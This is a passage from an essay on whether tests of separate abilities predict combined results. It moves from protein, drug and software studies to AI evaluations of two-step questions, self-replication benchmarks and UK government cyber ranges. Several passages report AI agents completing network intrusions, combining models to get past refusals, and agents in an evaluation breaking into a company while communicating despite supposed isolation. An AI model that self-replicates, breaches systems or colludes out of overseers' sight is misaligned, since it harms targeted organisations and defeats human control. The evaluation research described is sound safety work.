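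An alternative is to test a random sample of combinations of all sizes. Park and colleagues found that explaining 90% of the variation took a median of 5% of all combinations, leaving aside the three smallest datasets. Of two datasets with 65,536 combinations each, one needed 99 measurements and the other more than 16,000. In the second, 99.9% of the variants were at the lower limit of measurement, and it is hard to tell which change broke a protein that doesn't work at all. Park and colleagues suggest testing single and double changes in several distantly related working proteins instead of one, and using instruments with a wider range. The equivalent for AI would be to test pairs of capabilities in several quite different systems.

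### Good forecasts of fitness and bad forecasts of the path

A small error in a forecast matters more when many later steps depend on it. Sailer and Harms (2017) studied this in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, using six datasets on bacteria, a mould and HIV. Each dataset gives a measure of the organism's fitness for all 32 combinations of five genetic changes.

In the first dataset, single changes explained 94.0% of the variation in fitness, pairs 3.8%, groups of three 1.2%, groups of four 0.9% and the group of five 0.1%. In four of the six datasets, a model that ignored all interactions among three or more changes gave fitness values within 15% of the real ones. So far this agrees with Park and colleagues.

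Sailer and Harms then asked in which of the 120 possible orders evolution would pick up the five changes. In their model, a change that improves fitness more is more likely to spread next, so the probability of each order depends on the fitness of every combination along the way. Adding the four-way interactions in the first dataset moved 29% of the total probability to different orders, even though these interactions explained less than 1% of the variation in fitness. Small interactions can have this effect because they change which of several similar steps is slightly better, and an early difference changes the choices available later.

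Predictions of paths from small combinations were even worse. In the fourth dataset, Sailer and Harms first predicted paths from the effect of each change alone on the ancestral organism. The predicted paths overlapped the true ones by 53% after two steps and 39% after three. Adding the measurements for every pair necessarily made the two-step forecast perfect, but it made the longer forecasts worse, reducing the overlap to 26% after three steps and zero after four. Even with measurements for every combination of up to four changes, the overlap for the full five steps was zero.

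Noise may explain part of this failure, because these forecasts calculate interactions from differences between individual measurements, the method that Dupic and colleagues criticise. But noise and a badly chosen scale are unlikely to explain all the high-order interactions. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (2017), by the same two researchers, corrected seven datasets for nonlinear scales and still found statistically significant high-order interactions in every one.

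An AI system on a long task also chooses among similar options at each step, so a rule that accurately predicts how often it succeeds could be useless for predicting which options it will choose.

### Three antibiotics predicted from two

Antibiotics allow a more direct test, because researchers have predicted the effects of large combinations using only results from smaller ones. In *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria*, Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012) measured how fast the bacterium *E. coli* grows with one drug or two, as a fraction of its growth with none. If drugs do not interact, the fraction for a combination is the product of the fractions for each drug alone. In their opening example, growth is 0.58 with chloramphenicol, 0.47 with ofloxacin and 0.39 with trimethoprim.

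| Drugs together | Growth expected from multiplying | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol and ofloxacin | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Ofloxacin and trimethoprim | 0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Chloramphenicol and trimethoprim | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Every pair departs from the product, one of them so far that growth stops, yet the three drugs together give the product almost exactly. Wood and colleagues wanted to know whether such results need a special three-drug interaction or follow from the pairs. If the pairs are enough, growth with drugs i, j and k should be

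g(ijk) = g(i)g(jk) + g(j)g(ik) + g(k)g(ij) − 2g(i)g(j)g(k).

The formula starts from the product of the three single results. For each pair, it takes the pair's result minus the product of its two single results, multiplies that difference by the growth with the remaining drug, and adds it to the total. In the example, the large differences mostly cancel, and the formula gives about 0.07. The plain product happens to be closer to the measured 0.11, but it can't show how the pairs interact.

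The formula did far better than multiplication over many combinations and doses. In the main experiments with three and four drugs, it explained 90% of the variation in growth, while multiplication explained 33%. In a survey of 93 further three-drug combinations, the figures were 95% and 29%. The formula also worked for a three-drug combination in *Staphylococcus aureus*, a very different bacterium. None of its numbers were fitted to three-drug results, so this is much better evidence for testing small combinations than the fit to proteins. *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* reports similar success with up to ten antibiotics, using a model that accounts for dose.

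Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*. They tested eight antibiotics at three doses each in combinations of up to five drugs, including 13,608 five-drug mixtures. They measured a three-drug interaction as the measured growth minus the value from the formula above, so every such interaction is an error in the forecast that Wood and colleagues would have made. For four and five drugs, they subtracted the effects expected from all the smaller sets, including sets of three and four. Interactions became more common as they added drugs, and a growing share showed *antagonism*, meaning that the bacteria grew better than expected from the smaller combinations.

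The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures and different doses. Wood and colleagues report how much of the overall variation a formula explains, whereas Tekin and colleagues count the combinations whose rescaled error exceeds a fixed cutoff. A formula can explain most of the variation even if its error often exceeds that cutoff. Tekin and colleagues also chose doses that cut growth by only 1%, 5% or 10% when used alone, while the three drugs in the example above each cut it by 42% to 61%. A formula that works well with strong doses may not work as well with weak ones.

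The count also depends on the scale used to measure interactions. In *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) point out that measures like the one Tekin and colleagues used take a product as the baseline but subtract it instead of dividing by it. Subtracting and dividing agree on the direction of an interaction between two parts but can disagree when there are three or more. When Chitra and colleagues applied a purely additive measure to the drug data, they found significantly less five-drug antagonism.

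This weakens the claim that high-order interactions are everywhere, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. If the formula predicts growth of 0.30 and the bacteria grow at 0.50, the forecast is off by 0.20, whatever the difference is called. The drug studies support using results from pairs to make a first estimate for three or four drugs, but they don't support assuming that the estimate stays good as the number of drugs grows or the doses change.

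### Recorded software failures

Software engineers face the same rapid growth in combinations. A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many settings have to coincide before a program fails. NASA (2012) describes a failure that required two, an altitude adjustment of 0 metres and a flow rate below 2.2 litres per minute.

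Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for handling scientific data and compared them with earlier collections. No failure in the NASA reports depended on more than six settings. The same was true for an early web browser and an early web server, where one or two settings triggered more than 70% of the failures. In 15 years of medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws that were recorded in enough detail to judge, and the most complex failure depended on four settings. *Our Research Program*, a page from the American standards institute NIST, says that later work on thousands of failure reports found the same limit of six settings for all or nearly all of them.

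These figures come from failures that people noticed. Suppose each setting a fault needs turns up in one run out of ten, independently of the others. A fault that needs two settings then appears once in 100 runs, one that needs six appears once in a million, and one that needs ten appears once in 10 billion. Faults of the last kind could be common in the code but almost absent from the records. Also, only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough information to count the settings. On the other hand, Kuhn and colleagues counted doubtful conditions as necessary, so some of the failures they list as complex may be simpler.

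The software evidence also supports a different kind of test from the drug evidence. A single run of the program gives a value to all 20 inputs, so it tests 4,845 groups of four settings at once. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen runs could cover every group of four values, of which there are more than 48 million. Each of those runs still uses the whole program. Engineers can use a limit of six to decide which end-to-end tests to skip, but not to forecast how the whole program will behave from tests of its parts.

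One of the less encouraging results comes from the example closest to AI, the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. In a study cited by Kuhn and colleagues, testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the flaws in the planning software's ability to reach correct plans, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that covering combinations of settings may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder, which failed after a complex series of events blocked critical processes. The behaviour of an AI system working through a long task also depends on the order of events at almost every step.

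### Conditions that AI capabilities rarely meet

In all three fields, researchers can add or remove one part without changing the others. A biologist can change one amino acid, a pharmacologist can leave out one drug, and an engineer can alter one setting. An AI developer can similarly give a model or deny it a browser, a password or permission to send email. The abilities a model acquires in training are harder to separate. Planning a theft and talking an employee into giving up a login both draw on the model's grasp of language and of what people want, so training it to be worse at one would probably make it worse at the other. Forbidding the model to send messages prevents it from using persuasion but doesn't remove the ability, which may still help it guess what an employee will do.

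Without that separation, the developer cannot get the numbers for the interaction formula. Wood and colleagues measured bacterial growth in every case, whether they used one drug, two or three. The scores of 40, 30 and 25 in the staged theft come from three different tasks. None of them measures how often the system steals files with only one of the three abilities, and for a trained model that rate may have no clear meaning.

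The researchers could also run many cheap trials. Tekin and colleagues grew bacteria on plates with 384 wells, while a staged theft needs a mock company and people to run it. Most systems also fail most attempts at a very dangerous task, so the developer's results would cluster at the lower limit, as 99.9% of the protein researchers' variants did. As in the payment example, recording how far each attempt got would help, much as a more sensitive instrument helps with proteins.

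Finally, the experiments stayed within a fixed range of conditions. Most of the protein experiments left the majority of the chain unchanged, and Park and colleagues warn that high-order interactions might appear in a library large enough to include proteins with different folded shapes. The drug studies used a few strains of bacteria in laboratory broth. AI developers, however, keep replacing the model, and nobody knows whether a new model is more like the same protein with a few changes or one that folds differently. If abilities behave differently in the new model, tests of small combinations in the old one may not reveal this, which is the situation the horizontal condition describes.

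The pattern therefore applies best to parts that a developer can attach and detach. For one fixed model with a set of tools and permissions, on a task with graded results, a developer can reasonably start by assuming that pairs explain most of the interaction, then check some larger combinations chosen at random. For abilities inside the model, and especially for a change from one model to the next, evidence from the three fields shows only that simple rules are common in complicated systems. Even where the pattern applies, it is more useful for predicting typical results than for finding a single disastrous combination. In the worst protein datasets, about 2% of combinations were far from the forecast. At the same rate, about 20 of the 1,024 combinations of ten tools would be far from the forecast, and a developer could not tell from the forecast which ones.

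## Whether results on separate AI abilities predict results on combined tasks

The most direct way to find out whether component tests predict end-to-end results is to run both on the same AI model. Researchers have done this for tasks as short as a trivia question and as long as an attack on a company's network.

### Trivia questions that need two facts

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models questions that each required two facts. For example, giving the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* requires the facts that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. The models often gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately but got the combined question wrong. This happened for about 40% of the combined questions whose parts a model got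 right, a share called the *compositionality gap*. The gap did not shrink in the larger versions of GPT-3.

Newer models still have a gap between their results on separate steps and on combined questions. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses 18 kinds of combined question, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. It compares a wide range of models on four of these.

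| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 72% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers | 18% |

The share of combinations that a model failed despite knowing all their parts varied too much from task to task for an evaluator to predict combined results from a fixed failure rate. For a small version of Llama 3, it ranged from 20% on some kinds of question to 100% on others. Across the 18 kinds, the share of examples on which this model knew all the parts had no correlation with the share on which it also got the combination right, so its component scores did not predict which combined tasks it could do.

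Part of the reason may be that the model does not always use the separate abilities when it does the combined task. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the model's internal calculations to see whether the answer to the first step appeared before the answer to the second. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite first appeared clearly in English. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. A test of whether the model can name directors may therefore measure an ability it does not use to answer the combined question. However, whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, so its absence does not explain most of the failures.

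In work from 2026, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of two-step questions despite answering both parts correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports far worse results from an experiment with a set of 100,000 people. Models that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday usually could not answer when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such failures varied by subject or setting.

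### Arithmetic problems in pairs

Trivia questions test memory as much as reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoided this by linking 1,200 pairs of primary-school arithmetic problems, with the answer to the first used as a number in the second. They compared each model's score on the pairs with the product of its scores on the first and second problems tested separately.

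This baseline is not fitted to the combined results, so it forecasts any model's combined score from its component scores alone. The forecast was too high for most models, and the size of the error varied widely among models with similar scores on the separate problems. GPT-4o mini nearly matched the more expensive GPT-4o on the separate problems but fell much further short of its forecast on the pairs. Across four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive model's. No rule based only on the separate scores could have forecast both models in such a family correctly.

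Hosseini and colleagues then tested where the models went wrong. The models did about as well on problems with altered numbers as on the originals, so they had not simply memorised the answers. Some models failed the first problem merely because the second was also present. Putting an unrelated problem before the second one did little harm. But when the second problem depended on the first, models often got it wrong even after solving the first, because they overlooked details.

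These results favour the view that interactions are learnable, because each test measures a failure that was previously vague, and an evaluator could use that measurement to improve a forecast. However, the most useful number, the chance of solving the second problem after solving the first, comes from running the pair itself. Measuring it would save work only if the drop found on pairs also held for chains of five or ten problems, and an experiment with pairs cannot show that.

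### Models that can do every step

If a model fails a long problem, an evaluator can supply the answers to the intermediate steps and see whether it then succeeds. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and 354 mathematics problems in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. A more capable model had split each problem into steps. The six models tried every step separately, and then tried the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list plus the correct answer to each step. They had eight attempts at each, and one success counted as a pass.

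On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model passed every tested step but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to all those steps. This measure is stricter than the compositionality gap of Press and colleagues, because the answers would help a model that knows the parts but fails to recall them at the right moment.

The figures are weaker evidence against component tests than they appear. Wang and colleagues looked for problems on which one fairly weak model could do the steps but not the whole, so the percentages describe a set selected to show such failures. Grading errors also inflated the percentages, which fall to between 24% and 37% without the suspect cases. Wang and colleagues then rechecked 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures of combination and found faulty reference answers in five. A different model of similar size, given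 the answers to the steps, solved 16 of the 18 at least once.

The list of parts also left out the final step of each problem, in which the model combines the intermediate answers. Wang and colleagues never tested this step alone, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that fails even when given every intermediate answer has therefore failed at a step that nobody measured. This problem is common in component tests, because people usually list the abilities a task visibly requires and leave out the work of combining them.

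Even so, some of the failures were real. On one problem, a small model solved both steps in all eight attempts, but when given both answers it still failed to solve the whole problem in eight attempts. Another model solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help. Combining steps seems to be easier in programming. In a trial with ten coding problems, the success rate rose from 6.5% with no help to 41.2% with a list of steps and 88.8% with working code for the steps. None of the six models in the main experiment was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in September 2026, so the experiment's percentages may overstate the problem for current systems.

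### Errors that make later errors likelier

The assumption that each step has its own fixed chance of success is less plausible for longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words turn by turn and asked for the running total. The models only had to look up numbers and add them, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

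Small models made almost no mistakes on a single turn, but larger models kept answering correctly for many more turns. A component test of one turn would have shown hardly any difference between them. Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and found that models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. This happened with larger models too, but not with models trained to reason in writing before each answer.

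How this pattern breaks the product rule depends on which score the forecaster uses. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 until its first mistake, and with probability 0.50 after that. Its chance of getting ten steps right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. An evaluator who averages over all the steps in many complete ten-step runs will find a success rate of about 0.969 per step, because the average includes steps that follow a mistake. Raising that rate to the tenth power gives only 0.73. This forecast is too low because the mistakes cluster in a few runs, leaving more runs than expected with no mistakes.

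The error goes the other way when the model has to notice and repair a mistake. A test that always starts from a clean record then overstates the model's chance of success, because it never measures the model in the state where it performs worst. An evaluator can correct for this by testing steps from both clean and damaged starting points. Sinha and colleagues showed that damaged starting points can be created deliberately, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for them to occur in a full run.

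### Training can change the whole without changing the parts

Models with the same basic skills can also differ in how well they combine them, depending on their training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues first taught a model simple operations on strings of letters. They then trained it on problems that applied one operation to the result of another, using reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers. The model learned to solve combinations that had not appeared in training, including some with more than two operations. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task whose basic operations the model already knew. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have these effects.

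The model knew all the operations before the second stage, so a list of the operations it knew would not show whether it could combine them. A developer who repeated only the tests of the individual operations after such training might conclude that nothing important had changed.

A model's scores on separate tasks can improve while its score on the combined task gets worse. Hosseini and colleagues trained one model on solutions to the ordinary arithmetic problems. Its scores on both the separate problems and the pairs rose for the first 100 rounds of training. By 400 rounds, its score on the separate problems was still rising, but its score on the pairs had dropped.

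Both experiments suggest that combining abilities is itself an ability, which an evaluator could test like any other. If this skill transfers between tasks, as the work of Yuan and colleagues suggests it may, a developer could measure it on harmless tasks and add the result to a forecast for dangerous ones. But the tasks in that work had exact answers and a few simple operations, and nobody has shown that skill at combining string operations predicts skill at combining persuasion with computer intrusion well.

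### Written biology tests and work in a laboratory

Models have scored well on written questions about laboratory biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If these scores predicted practical usefulness, such a model would greatly help a beginner in the laboratory.

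Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow. The internet-only group's success rate was the baseline.

In the study by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. These percentages represent about four and five people, so they are weak evidence of a difference in either direction. On the separate tasks, the group with AI did somewhat better in four out of five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.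 Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest harm, no effect, or a large benefit.

The trial is good evidence that high written scores did not give beginners a dramatic advantage in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about small effects, and models have improved a great deal since then. It also does not show that the models' abilities interacted badly with one another, because the results depended on the novice too. The novice has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand, and the written test measures none of this. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcomes in advance, which protects against choosing a favourable result afterwards but is not the same as forecasting the results from the written scores.

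### The abilities needed for self-replication

Evaluators often test only the component abilities of a dangerous task. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, extracting a model's files, installing them on other computers, and staying in operation there for long periods.

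The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. Black and colleagues still concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, because they struggled with some necessary abilities, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. This conclusion assumes that a system will fail at the combined task if it lacks any necessary ability. That assumption is reasonable as long as the missing ability really is necessary and the system can't work around it.

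Forecasting an actual success rate from these scores would be much harder. A score of 50% means that the model has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds in a single attempt only 6.7% of the time. Suppose that replication takes four stages and the model scores 50% on each. If one failure ends the whole attempt, multiplying the four single-attempt rates gives a success rate of about 2 in 100,000. If the model can try each stage ten times, the rate is 0.5⁴, or about 6 in 100. The same scores therefore produce forecasts that differ by a factor of about 3,000. *RepliBench* measured only the components, so there is no end-to-end result to check either forecast against.

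### Scores on hacking tasks and complete network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published results for both separate abilities and combined tasks in computer intrusion. Its component tests are short tasks such as finding a weakness in a website or working out how a program operates. Its end-to-end tests take place on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) explains that even its expert-level short tasks only test particular skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps together.

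The Last Ones range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its objective as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database by using stolen credentials and moving between machines. The task is similar to the invented theft from a mock company, but it involves no employees to persuade.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports short-task scores that readers can compare with the early results on the cyber range.

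| Model | Success on expert-level short tasks | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |

Scores on the short tasks give some information about performance on the range. The model with the lowest score never completed the range, and the two with higher, similar scores each completed it a few times. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and ten attempts at the range give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

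Multiplying success rates from the short tasks gives a very poor forecast for the range. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert-level task, a model that passes 70% of those tasks would complete the range about once in 90,000 attempts. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and treating each milestone as one expert-level task would give 0.7⁹, or about 4 in 100. Both forecasts are below the observed rate, and they differ so much only because of how finely the forecaster divides the attack. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert-level task, and a model inside the range can retry when something fails. A useful forecast would need a success rate for steps like those in the range, with the same opportunity to retry.

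Small changes in the success rate at each step also have a large effect on the chance of completing the range. If all 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, completing the range 3 times in 10 would require a 96.3% success rate at each step, and completing it 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. A component test with 100 trials could easily miss that difference.

A month later, the best models performed almost equally well on the short tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. On The Last Ones, however, the new Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 3. Two equally able models would differ this much by chance more than a third of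 the time, so these results alone do not prove that one was better. The new Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Once every model scores near 100% on the short tasks, those tasks cannot forecast differences in what the models do with the same skills. A protein experiment has the same limit when most variants are already at the top of the measurable scale. Harder short tasks would help for a while, and so would measuring partial progress on the range. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would have given 3 for Mythos Preview and 0 for Opus 4.6.

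### A forecast that failed

AISI built harder ranges because models were completing its existing ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest result. Zero Energy simulates the network of a research company with stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route to the target. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts that ran to completion, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

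According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI had forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts.

AISI, an expert body, made a badly wrong prediction about an end-to-end test, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that a system will fail. The error is weaker evidence about whether component scores can predict results on combined tasks, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that AISI derived its prediction from component scores. The prediction was also about how quickly models would improve. A forecaster with a perfect rule for combining component scores could have made the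 same mistake by underestimating how later models would score on the components.

The test itself may also have contributed to the surprise. Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a faulty setting gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended, though it did not give them login details. A forecast for the range as designed therefore does not strictly apply to the range the models attacked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company. No people were defending the network, a Windows security feature was off, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

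The models' methods are more troubling for anyone who relies on component tests. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to check them, and built their own tools. AISI said that none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. If original security research made the difference, a forecast based on the older tests would have omitted the most important component. Jackson and colleagues raised this problem of failures that nobody has listed. Evaluators can now write a component test for the new ability, though they learned that they needed one by running the whole task. The ability may still combine with the old ones in a predictable way.

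### Several models working together

A test of one model can also miss what several models do together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (ICML 2025) that people can misuse models in combination even when each one appears safe when tested alone. One model may be very capable but refuse harmful requests, while another complies but is too weak to do much alone. Their separate results are then the wrong baseline for the pair. An evaluator could foresee the general danger by asking what each model contributes, but would need to test combinations of models to measure it.

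Agents can also work together without anyone planning it. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that studies the autonomous abilities of AI systems, published an account of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company during a cybersecurity evaluation. They were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but METR found that they had communicated and that many had acted jointly. Testing a single isolated agent would not have measured this cooperation. The incident shows that evaluators can be wrong about how agents are connected as well as about what each agent can do. It did not test a forecast based on the agents' separate abilities, so it cannot show whether such a forecast would have worked.

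### Blind prediction as the deciding test

Almost all of this evidence is limited because researchers explained the difference between results on separate abilities and results on combined tasks only after measuring both. Predicting the combined results before seeing them would be a much stricter test of whether anyone has found a rule for how abilities combine.

For a network attack, evaluators could choose a set of component tests, including some that cover two abilities together, fix the tools and the time allowed, and run the tests on several models. They would then write down a composition rule and use it to forecast each model's success rate and average progress on a range that no model had attempted, with an interval for each forecast. They would run the range only after recording these forecasts. Someone who had not seen the component scores should make a rival forecast from a simpler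 source, such as the trend in earlier models' results, because a composition rule is useful only if it predicts better than that source.

The possible results bear on the different views in different ways:

- If the forecasts are accurate for new combinations and new models, capabilities interact by a rule that people can learn, at least within the tested range.
- If forecasts from component tests keep failing but forecasts from restricted or partial runs of the same system succeed, running the system supplies something that the component scores lack. That would fit the weak emergence view, though it would not prove that no shortcut exists.
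- If models with the same component results keep giving different results on the whole, evaluators would need to add components or give up on that set of tests.

No result would establish strong emergence, because a failed forecast might always be due to something the evaluators left out. Failure would still matter in practice, especially if it continued after several serious attempts to improve the rule.

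Testing a forecast also requires enough attempts. If the forecast success rate of 30% is exactly right, ten attempts will give between one and six successes about 96% of the time, so a wide range of results would seem to confirm it. A hundred attempts would usually give between 21 and 39 successes, making a wrong forecast much easier to detect.

No published evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities appears to have made a blind prediction of this kind. The failed forecast for Zero Energy was made in advance but, as far as the published accounts show, was not based on component results. Hosseini and colleagues' rule could have produced blind predictions, but it was wrong for most models. The nearest success comes from ordinary benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that scores on simpler tests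 accurately predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. However, the agents' results already existed when the researchers made the comparison, and their rule used general ability rather than the particular abilities that a task combines.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to testing whether component scores predict results on network attacks. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy as $168, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000. Building the range is harder. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI already runs component tests and ranges on the same models, and it plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy. It could publish a forecast based on each new model's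 component scores before running that model on the range.

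## Whether sudden gains in larger models show unpredictability

AI researchers usually call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and larger ones have it. This meaning has little to do with how abilities combine. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined the word this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

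Failing to extrapolate from small models to large ones is different from failing to infer what a system does from its parts. Suppose a developer trains a small, a medium and a large model. The first two complete no staged thefts in 100 trials each, and the large one completes 9. Extrapolation over size has failed, because nothing in the smaller models' results indicated that the large one would succeed. But the developer could still have predicted the result from the large model's own scores, since its success rates for planning, persuasion and intrusion with a login multiply to 0.09. A steady trend over size can also give a good forecast even when no rule connects the thefts with the three abilities.

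A developer who wants to forecast a combined ability in a model that doesn't exist yet faces both problems. The model's component scores are also unknown, so the developer has to extrapolate each one across model sizes and then apply a composition rule. This can work even when extrapolating the combined result directly does not.

### Jumps in arithmetic and word meaning

The best-known sudden gain is in adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

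Few people would have guessed the third figure from the first two. But the second model is only about twice the size of the first, while the third is more than 13 times the size of the second. With no model in between, the results cannot show whether accuracy jumped at some size or rose steadily.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. One shows how failures in smaller models can mislead experts. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible. Google's 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, later scored well above chance without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

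### The choice of metric

Wei and colleagues recognised that gradual progress could look like a jump on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) develops this idea into a general explanation.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. Let p be the chance that the model gets a single token right, and suppose that p rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has L tokens and the test demands that all of them be correct, then

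accuracy ≈ p^L.

This is the product baseline with L equal steps. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number is about L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The same outputs can therefore show a sudden jump on one measure and steady progress on the other.

Suppose, to simplify, that every answer to the addition problems has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits.

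Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing measure, which earlier tests had too few problems to detect.

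Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, both of which score an answer as either right or wrong. They also created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sharp enough measure.

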